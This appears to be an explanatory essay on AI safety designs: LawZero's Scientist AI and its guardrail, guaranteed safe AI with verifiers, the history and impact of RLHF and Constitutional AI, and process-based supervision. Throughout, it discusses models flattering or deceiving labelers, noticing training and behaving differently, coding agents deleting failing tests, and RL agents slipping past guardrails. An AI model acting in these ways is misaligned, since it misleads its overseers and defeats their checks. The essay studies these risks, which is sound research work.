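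Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims, a step the authors call contextualization. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website stated it. The system then has to find the best explanation for the statement. One possible explanation is that the Earth is flat, but that fits badly with everything else.

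The same treatment would apply to a coding agent's report that it has fixed a payment page. Suppose 70% of such repairs work, and the agent reports success for 95% of the repairs that work and 60% of those that don't. Given a report of success, the chance that the page works is 0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 79%. An ordinary language model trained on many such reports learns to predict the words "the page is fixed", while the Scientist AI would learn how likely those words are to be true.

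For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps in a chain of thought. The predictor, the network that estimates probabilities, gives each statement a probability, and the final answer averages over them. People can read these statements. Because the statements also contribute to the answer during training, an explanation that looks good but doesn't support its conclusion should make the training score worse. By the paper's own account, this only partly solves the problem of hidden knowledge, since a network may hold information that never appears in words.

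### Why the predictor should have no goals

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for non-specialists by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and the degree to which it pursues goals. It proposes keeping the intelligence and limiting the other two. Goals are limited mainly through training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers cannot change its training score. An assistant trained with RLHF may learn to flatter people because flattery earns better ratings, whereas the predictor is scored on how well it explains existing records, so changing people's minds would not improve its score.

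This condition, called consequence invariance, also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well they do in use. A company that shipped whichever version customers liked best would be selecting for effects on customers, which would break the condition even if the company never used reinforcement learning. Developers may add later observations to the data for the next training run, as long as they treat those observations like any other record.

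Predictions can also affect the world unintentionally. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The 2026 version instead treats each published answer as an event whose effects the predictor can estimate. If several answers would each prove true once published, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect.

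The same software contains the guardrail. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without that step. It blocks the step if the odds of harm would rise by more than a set limit. For example, if running the script would raise the chance of lost records from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds would rise about tenfold, and a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block it. The predictor could check another company's agent in the same way. Bengio and colleagues see this as one of the main uses of a Scientist AI, along with scientific research and the safer development of more capable AI.

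The 2025 paper adds a claim about scale. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the predictor closer to it. A Scientist AI should therefore become safer as it grows, whereas the authors cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception. But training never quite reaches the best solution, so the 2026 paper asks how likely it is to stop at a dangerous predictor along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm above an accepted level. The answer is a short inequality:

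chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors are sorted into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

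The proof takes only a few lines, and the result depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. For *C*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training should not favour dangerous predictors, because it does not reward their effects. For *R*, they argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and to cause such harm it would have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

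However, mistakes in a neural network are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of predictors have learned the false rule that reassuring messages are harmless. That one rule could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be 1%. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't assume independence and the figure is only an illustration. The paper also argues that broad errors tend to raise the training error, which puts a predictor in a different band, and it requires training to give real weight to questions about harm. This should help where the training data contain such cases, but it doesn't give *R* a value.

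Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Random parameters almost never produce a good predictor, so researchers can't draw networks at random and count the dangerous ones among those that predict well. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

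### What LawZero has tested

There is little experimental evidence so far, and the only experiment among the papers on LawZero's research page tests ordinary language models. Fornasiere and other researchers disturbed a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, at one sentence in a text. They either masked some of the activations or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, found the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes mask activations during training, so a model that notices the masking might be able to tell that it is being trained, and could then behave differently. This is a reason to worry about standard models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would be any better.

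Bengio and colleagues list the main tests of their design as future work, including whether contextualization works as intended and whether a predictor trained mostly on claims can answer questions about facts. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale.

The authors suggest an experiment that would bear directly on the safety condition. They would take an existing language model, train it further with their objective on contextualized data, and look for advantages in safety and reasoning. A fair comparison would be another copy of the model, trained further in the usual way until it was equally capable. If the first copy deceived people less, LawZero would have evidence for a safer design at a small fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. The evidence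 would still be indirect, because the full proposal does not start from an ordinary language model, which has already learned to imitate people.

For now, the strongest claims about performance go beyond the theory. LawZero announced the safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), where it says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument supports something like this within the design, because the same training pushes the predictor towards accurate answers and away from coordinated deception. It does not establish that the predictor would match a standard model trained on the same budget. The paper treats competitive performance as a separate question that depends on further assumptions, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of very large amounts of data and computing. The alignment tax of a Scientist AI is therefore unknown.

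### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, introduced an approach that would require a proof of safety instead of the estimated probability of harm that Bengio's design offers. The paper starts from the fact that testing can reveal a fault but can't show that there are none. Its approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

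For the coding agent, the specification might require that every paid order keeps exactly one payment record. The world model would describe the shop's database and every command the agent can run on it. Before an edit went live, the verifier would have to prove that no permitted sequence of commands could break the rule. Engineers already prove properties like this for some small, critical programs. Describing what will happen when an agent emails customers is much harder, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people respond.

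The approach does not specify how a developer should train the system. A company could train an agent in the usual way and run only the edits that pass the verifier, which would add a safeguard without changing the agent's design. The design would change if the company trained a system to write programs together with their proofs, or limited the system to a form that a verifier can handle. To become a new foundation for AI, the approach would have to be practical for tasks much less structured than updating a database.

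The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA, among others, for support. Both approaches depend on a world model and a definition of harm, and a Scientist AI might supply the theories that a verifier needs.

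### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system that can predict the results of any action can easily be turned into one that chooses actions. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how in the 2025 paper. A user asks what to do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. A simple program can automate this process. The predictor still has no goals of its own, but the combined system can use all the predictor's knowledge to pursue a goal supplied by the user and the program.

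The authors reply that the predictor's honesty addresses accidental loss of control. To prevent misuse, they also propose guardrails based on the Scientist AI, security around access to it, and laws. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has recruited a prominent board partly for this reason. These precautions are sensible, but they work only as long as somebody maintains them, and a thief who copied the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

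Commercial use creates the same difficulty even without bad intent. Companies want agents because agents can do people's work, and Bengio has described the pressure to automate as "irresistible". He has since tried to meet this demand. Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in his introduction to an interview recorded in April 2026 that Bengio has extended the design and believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. However, the July 2026 paper does not address the safety of agents built on the predictor or the behaviour of several interacting predictors, and LawZero says it is still researching agents. A company that wants an agent therefore can't yet rely on the published guarantee.

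This objection is weaker against the other proposals. MIRI wanted to learn how to aim powerful optimizers at chosen tasks, so it never relied on keeping them free of goals. A verifier examines what a system may do and can reject a harmful action whether or not the system has goals. It fails instead when its model or specification leaves something out.

### Leaving something out of the specification

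A specification that omits backups allows an agent to delete them. The proof that every paid order keeps its record would still be valid, but the shop would lose its data after the next power failure. Similarly, if the world model omits a second program that copies changes to another database, an edit that is safe in the model may be destructive in reality. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can begin with narrow tasks and cautious rules, and a written specification at least gives critics something definite to correct. This approach works best for databases and machines, and worst for harms such as manipulation, which people can't yet define even in ordinary language.

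Bengio and colleagues face a version of this problem because their guardrail needs a definition of harm. They concede that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the definition need not be that good. Developers would use it only in the guardrail and in the safety analysis, never as a training target, so the predictor would not learn to exploit its gaps. Developers can also write the definition in ordinary language, and the predictor can assess an action under several readings of it. If the action looks dangerous under one plausible reading, the estimated risk goes up.

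The reply is fairly convincing for a predictor that only answers questions. It is weaker when the predictor serves as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, because the developer may keep training the agent with the guardrail in place. Reinforcement learning would then reward any harmful action that gets past the guardrail and completes the task, so the gaps in the definition would matter again.

Even with a good definition, the guardrail can fail because small risks accumulate. Suppose it allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by 1%. If these increases compound, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000, although every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a sequence of safe steps isn't necessarily safe as a whole. They suggest a total risk budget that the system uses up as it goes, but leave its design to future work. The guardrail also depends on inaction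 being safe, which is often true for a coding agent but not for a system that advises doctors in an emergency.

Even a perfect predictor can be wrong when relevant data are missing. The guarantee concerns the probabilities that the data support, which may differ from the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that a new kind of script is dangerous, an honest predictor may estimate its risk as low.

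### Arriving too late

Wiblin also reports the most practical criticism of Scientist AI, which is that leading companies advance so fast, and matching them costs so much, that it may arrive too late to matter. The same concern about timing helped end MIRI's project. It is especially serious for a new foundation because the switching cost in the adoption inequality is so large. A developer of a Scientist AI would have to rewrite an enormous collection of text, train a network on it without starting from an existing language model, and pay for the Explainer's extra computation. Scientist AI would probably need fewer changes to chips than a replacement for gradient descent, since its predictor is still a neural network.

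In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer with a strategy they call anytime preparedness. They pursue quick, less ambitious solutions alongside the full design, so that something is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives. They also argue that countries would find it easier to agree on limits for risky agents if a safer system offered many of the same benefits. For this argument to hold, a Scientist AI must be good enough that countries would accept giving up the alternatives, though it need not outcompete them.

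A guardrail for other companies' agents is the most likely early product, because customers could buy it without changing how they train their AI. Iulian Serban, who leads research and development at LawZero, calls the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI. Even a guardrail must be able to predict the effects of an agent's actions, so LawZero can't fall too far behind the companies whose systems it hopes to check. Scientist AI would change how customers build AI only if it later replaced the agent too.

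## The history of learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has influenced how AI systems are built much more than any proposal for a new foundation. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI made it work for large neural networks in 2017, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all used it to turn language models into assistants. It is the one case in which safety researchers' work became a standard part of building AI assistants. People who know its history well still disagree about whether RLHF made AI safer or mainly helped companies sell it.

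### How the method works

RLHF suits tasks in which people can recognise good work but can't define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores scrambled eggs from the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a crude formula may score well without doing what people want. The paper connects this difficulty with the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours. It proposes training a second network to predict which behaviour people prefer and using the predictions as the reward.

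With a language model, the developer usually starts with imitation. Contractors, known as labelers, write good replies to a set of requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the loss for this stage, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | request, reply so far)

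A token is a word or word fragment, and the sum runs over every token in the labeler's reply. The loss is small when the model gives each token a high probability. Engineers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

Comparisons come next. The model writes several replies to the same request, and a labeler decides which is better. The developer uses these decisions to train a reward model, a network that reads a request and a reply and produces a single number, *r*. Two such numbers give a prediction of the labeler's choice:

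chance that the labeler prefers A to B = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Suppose a shop owner asks why her payment page rejects some cards. Reply A explains the fault and gets a reward of 2, while reply B is vague and gets 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the labeler prefers A. This chance depends only on the gap between the rewards, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training minimises a loss, which is −log of the chance that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more.

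In the last step, the model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers don't have to read these answers, which is what makes the method affordable. But the reward model has seen only a limited sample of replies and can be badly wrong about unusual ones. If it has learned that labelers like warmth, training may push the model towards gushing praise that no labeler would have chosen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from the one they started with:

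reward used in training = *r* − β × log(probability of the reply under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a gushing reply might score 3 but be 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 1.5, which leaves the reply with 1.5. A plain reply that scores 2 and is no more likely than before keeps the full 2, so training favours it. The model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes if β is too small, and hardly learns from the labelers at all if β is too large.

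### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017. Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, say that their 2017 algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. The earlier work dealt with small problems and relied on hand-designed features. The 2017 team made the approach work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots.

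Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. Between 15 minutes and 5 hours of feedback was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks without seeing the true score, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of feedback also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious scoring formula. On some tasks the agents did better with human feedback than with the true score, perhaps because people rewarded partial progress.

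In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano explained why he had wanted this result. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they had no interest in the harder question of what to do when people can't judge an AI system's work. Christiano's answers to that question were iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail. His colleague Geoffrey Irving favoured debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Amplification and debate both require a model to learn from scarce human judgments, so Christiano thought RLHF had to come first.

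He tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. Irving built a larger team in 2018, which in 2019 published a version that continued text in a chosen style and wrote summaries. A 2020 paper improved the summaries enough that Christiano considered the method ready for products. That paper also measured how the summaries got worse when the model was optimized too heavily against the reward model. Yudkowsky praised the researchers for anticipating this failure, according to a comment on *What just happened?*, although he had little faith in the wider plan.

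In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the whole procedure to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Most of these requests came from people trying out earlier versions of the model.

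Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Other labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the model had not merely learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it, though Ouyang and colleagues call the check preliminary.

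InstructGPT also behaved better in several ways that matter for safety. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

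The training also made the model worse at some things. InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, on a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed a little of the original pretraining into the last step, so that training maximised:

average of (*r* − drift penalty) + γ × average of log(probability of pretraining text)

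The first part rewards replies that labelers would like, and the second rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. With γ at zero, this is RLHF as described above. With a positive γ, the model regained most of the lost performance, and labelers liked its replies just as much. The tax had come largely from the model forgetting things during fine-tuning, not from any conflict between good behaviour and skill. Other alignment taxes may have equally ordinary causes, so there is reason to look for those causes before accepting the loss.

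### DeepMind, Anthropic and Constitutional AI

RLHF reached the other two companies largely through people who had worked on it at OpenAI. Ngo, who saw part of this from the inside, describes it in *What just happened?*. Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2020 he and a colleague started Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chat model trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". He later said a real chatbot needed RLHF.

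Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the company set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It argued that researchers used to have an excuse for studying alignment only in theory or in toy systems, because no general-purpose AI existed, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Ngo replies that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. In a second paper, Anthropic trained the assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT.

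In late 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system. The developer writes a list of principles, called the "constitution", such as that replies should not help anyone commit a crime. Suppose a user asks how to run stolen card numbers through a shop's payment page. The model first drafts a reply, which may well be both helpful and harmful. It then criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on many of these rewritten replies.

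Reinforcement learning follows, as in ordinary RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons about harm. Given two replies and a principle, it picks the reply that better fits the principle. Labelers still compare replies for helpfulness, and the reward model learns from both sets of comparisons. This method costs less than paying people to read thousands of unpleasant exchanges. It also lets anyone read and dispute the principles, which is hardly possible with the scattered judgments of 40 contractors.

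It also means that nobody checks most of the judgments about harm. If the judging model misses a kind of harmful reply, the assistant learns that such replies are acceptable, and both models may miss the same kinds because they share the same pretraining. Ngo complains that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI when it should have looked for principled ways for people to verify AI behaviour. He also thinks that "harmless" soon came to mean inoffensive. In his reading, three of the six kinds of harm listed in a later Anthropic paper on testing models concern ideology, such as social bias and offensive text, and only one, the leaking of personal information, is clearly non-partisan.

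### A different way to build an assistant

RLHF meets the design condition, but only for the final stage of building. It changes what the model is rewarded for in training, and the finished assistant has no separate safety part that a user could switch off. RLHF did not change the architecture or the pretraining, which MIRI and LawZero wanted to change.

The size of the change also depends on what developers would have done without RLHF. Few companies would sell a raw pretrained model to the public as an assistant, so the fair comparison is with supervised fine-tuning. Christiano holds that imitation "works nearly as well". Ngo disputes this by citing the finding about the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but he mistakenly says that the larger model it beat had already had supervised fine-tuning. The larger model was plain GPT-3, so the result shows the combined value of all the human data, including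 the demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline fine-tuned on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. Under the formula for comparisons, a one-point gap in reward would produce the same rate. So reinforcement learning improved on imitation, at least in the labelers' judgment. But the percentage doesn't measure how much better the replies were, since people may consistently prefer a reply that is only slightly better.

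Evidence from OpenAI's products points to a smaller effect. In 2022 the company sold text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and then text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 showed a real but modest improvement. A commenter on his essay who used these models most days noticed a great improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less obvious one after that.

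However, the comparison shows at most what the reinforcement learning step added, which is only part of what human feedback contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on the model outputs that people had rated highest, so human feedback shaped both models, but only the second used it as a reward. The two models may also have differed in their training data.

### What ChatGPT was worth

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat model trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and it became the fastest-growing consumer product to date. Christiano published his defence of RLHF two months later. He argued that RLHF was a necessary first step, because it is hard to interest people in how a basic method might fail before anyone has built it. He also argued that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' income at the time, and that by the time AI had improved enough for it to matter more, other people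 would certainly have developed it.

He thought it unwise in any case to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax system in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. He also argued that progress held back now would return as faster progress later, a version of the overhang argument.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that Christiano had picked a strange moment to call RLHF unimportant. He said RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of added investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. He also recalled Christiano doubting in earlier conversations that a lack of RLHF could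 be holding back commercial AI, because capabilities researchers would otherwise have been working on it already.

Christiano disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. He pointed out that OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka's description of the difference was certainly too simple, because ChatGPT came from a newer and stronger pretrained model, but that doesn't show how the newer model would have done without RLHF.

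Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on the claim. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept an effect of this size. Another commenter thought this total was too high and put the largest companies' spending nearer $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

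Christiano estimated that a lasting 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that a rise lasting a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. He put the total effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he believed that the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and so would have three to five times the effect. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

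If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the lowest share Habryka would accept, then on his figures it brought powerful AI forward by about four to eight weeks. Christiano later added a footnote with a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, and the method as a whole must have had a larger effect.

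Even the larger estimates are small compared with the decades over which people were then forecasting AI. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies in the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the labs that had been leading, and he expected regulation to be harder with both companies committed to AI.

### Whether others would have built it

Much of Christiano's defence depends on his belief that RLHF was coming anyway. He pointed out that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Better evidence would be an RLHF team at a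 company with no connection to Christiano's circle. Habryka knew of none apart from Anthropic's, which he did not count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

According to Ngo's history, people who described their work as alignment research developed the precursors of today's assistants at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. When each of them reasoned that somebody else would do it, that person was usually another alignment researcher reasoning the same way. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

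In Ngo's account, these researchers contributed more than RLHF. Amodei pressed OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because he argued that people can only give useful feedback to a model that can hold a meaningful conversation. Schulman's team built WebGPT, which could search the internet, and argued that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Several alignment researchers joined the project, although a member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them that the reasoning was poor. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

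Christiano, who says he did not support scaling up GPT-2, partly agrees. He thinks the stronger case against safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models, and that RLHF, the usual target of criticism, did much less harm.

Academics with no particular interest in AI safety had published the basic method before 2017, which counts against Ngo's version. The first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and Ngo doesn't describe it as a safety project. Once there was a strong language model and a known way of learning from preferences, some company would very probably have combined the two, though it is much harder to say when. Safety researchers may have brought RLHF forward by several years or by only a few months.

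If RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work also deserves less credit, except for what safety researchers did with the time it gained them. He hoped they would use that time for the next step, and he expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. By his own account, they needed models about a hundred times larger. He calls this the most convincing argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work on small models. Ngo is harsher, saying that the next step "never came", to a first approximation.

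Sam Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, still thinks RLHF was the right place to begin. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they would have had no RLHF results to compare it with, so they could not have known whether the debating helped or human judgments alone were enough. This is a good reason to study RLHF at some point before debate, but it doesn't show that anyone had to develop RLHF for commercial language models by 2022.

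### What further evidence could settle

An experiment could measure how much RLHF adds to imitation. Researchers would train two copies of one pretrained model with the same budget for human work, one on demonstrations only and the other with comparisons and reinforcement learning. Strangers would then use both models, and some would try to make them misbehave. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suspects that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones, an effect that tests of average quality would miss. The commenter also suspects that companies decide whether to release a product mostly by its bad answers.

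Something like the experiment seemed to happen by accident in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened its users. Habryka thought it had been trained on conversations but not with RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference in whether companies could sell such a product. Ngo uses the same example. But the belief that Sydney had no RLHF began as an outsider's guess. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing how it trained the model.

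Company records could also show who proposed RLHF at each company, what reasons they gave, and whether anyone else was working on it. Surveys and accounts might show how much of the new investment in 2023 investors attributed to ChatGPT. None of this evidence can show when RLHF would have arrived if the safety researchers had not worked on it, or how much companies would have spent on AI without ChatGPT. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 both depend on what would have happened without ChatGPT. They also differ in their general beliefs, since Christiano thinks that technologies mostly follow from fundamentals such as cheaper computing, while Habryka gives more weight to particular people and events.

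Ngo also distrusts Christiano's estimate because the first version of the essay did not mention ChatGPT. But he conceded in the comments that InstructGPT's results may be inflated because it was trained directly to please labelers. When he learned that Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 paper, he moved a little towards the view that the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### Safer design or more useful product

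RLHF meets the safety condition fairly well for everyday faults. InstructGPT invented fewer facts than the largest GPT-3, and greater capability can't explain the difference, because the two models have the same architecture and size and InstructGPT did slightly worse on several tests of skill. Few safety methods have been compared this fairly. But the baseline was again plain GPT-3, so some of the improvement probably came from the demonstrations rather than from reinforcement learning.

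The researchers who developed RLHF were mainly worried about capable systems that deceive people or take control from them. InstructGPT was too weak to test for that. In theory, RLHF may make such behavior more likely, because it rewards whatever people rate highly, and a clever enough system could earn high ratings by misleading them. Christiano accepts that such systems will probably try to do this. Some critics would rather keep a model that only predicts text and steer it with well-chosen prompts, since it isn't trained to please anyone. Christiano answers that asking such a model which action would bring about a desired result is just as dangerous. He thinks RLHF is probably no less safe than equally useful alternatives, but he is uncertain and says the question needs experiments.

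Another worry is that RLHF hides a model's faults without removing them, so that developers stop looking for the cause. Christiano doubts that developers would have looked any deeper if the faults had stayed visible, because they would have patched them by cruder means. Marks gives past safety work part of the credit for how AI systems behave in 2026. He writes that they could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, although they sometimes do a moderate amount. Ngo thinks most of what has gone better than expected was luck.

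Companies did not need to separate safety from usefulness before they adopted RLHF. A labeler who compares two replies makes a single choice that reflects honesty, politeness and usefulness together, and the reward model turns these choices into a single score for each reply. By training a model to raise that score, a company got a product that customers preferred, along with whatever safety the labelers had noticed and valued. The score did not account for deception that labelers could not detect.

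## Experiments on supervising steps instead of results

Labelers who compare finished replies can't see how a model arrived at them, so RLHF may reward a good-looking result that came from bad reasoning or a trick. Process-based training is meant to prevent this by rewarding each step on its merits. Researchers have compared it with outcome-based training in controlled experiments, and in 2023 it seemed to produce better answers and a safer model. But DeepSeek, the Chinese company that published the fullest account of how to train a reasoning model, rewarded only final answers when it taught its model to reason.

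### Ought's argument for judging steps

In 2022 the research group Ought gave two reasons to prefer process-based training. The first is that many important tasks have no results to train on. A company can measure within minutes whether a video keeps people watching, but developers can't wait thirty years to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine's effects was right before they can use it in training. Government policy and alignment research have the same problem. If AI learns only from measurable results, it will probably become good at persuading people and holding their attention before it becomes good at the long-range thinking that people need to manage AI. Ought was applying the idea of differential technological development to the skills of AI systems.

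People often trust work because they understand how somebody did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI for the same reason. Suppose a man asks whether iron supplements would help him. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or that tested people unlike him, and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these small tasks, and developers can train a model to do each one, without finding out whether the supplements worked.

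The second reason is safety. Outcome-based training can reward cheating, such as a coding agent deleting a failing test. Ought expected far more capable systems to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that was the easiest way to get a high score. When the reward comes from a reviewer's opinion of each edit, the agent gets no reward for tampering with later test results, though it still has a reason to make each edit look good to the reviewer.

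Ought also saw why developers might not want such systems. A developer with a system made of separate, understandable parts can almost always raise any single score by training all the parts together on the final result, but then the parts no longer have separate jobs that anyone can describe. Vision and language research had already moved toward this kind of training. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system would examine the reasons for each proposed change and reject changes that made it harder to understand. One reader of Ought's essay asked why operators under pressure to improve the final score would include such a rule. The reader thought cost would protect separate parts better, because a robot maker can connect a general vision network to a general movement network for much less than it would cost to train one network to do everything.

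### Agents built from readable parts

Christiano's view that language-model agents are unusually safe depends on comparing equally capable systems. For example, two coding agents might repair payment pages equally well. One is a very large model that produces the whole repair at once. The other uses a smaller model to write a plan, carry out each step and check the result, with a simple program passing text from one stage to the next.

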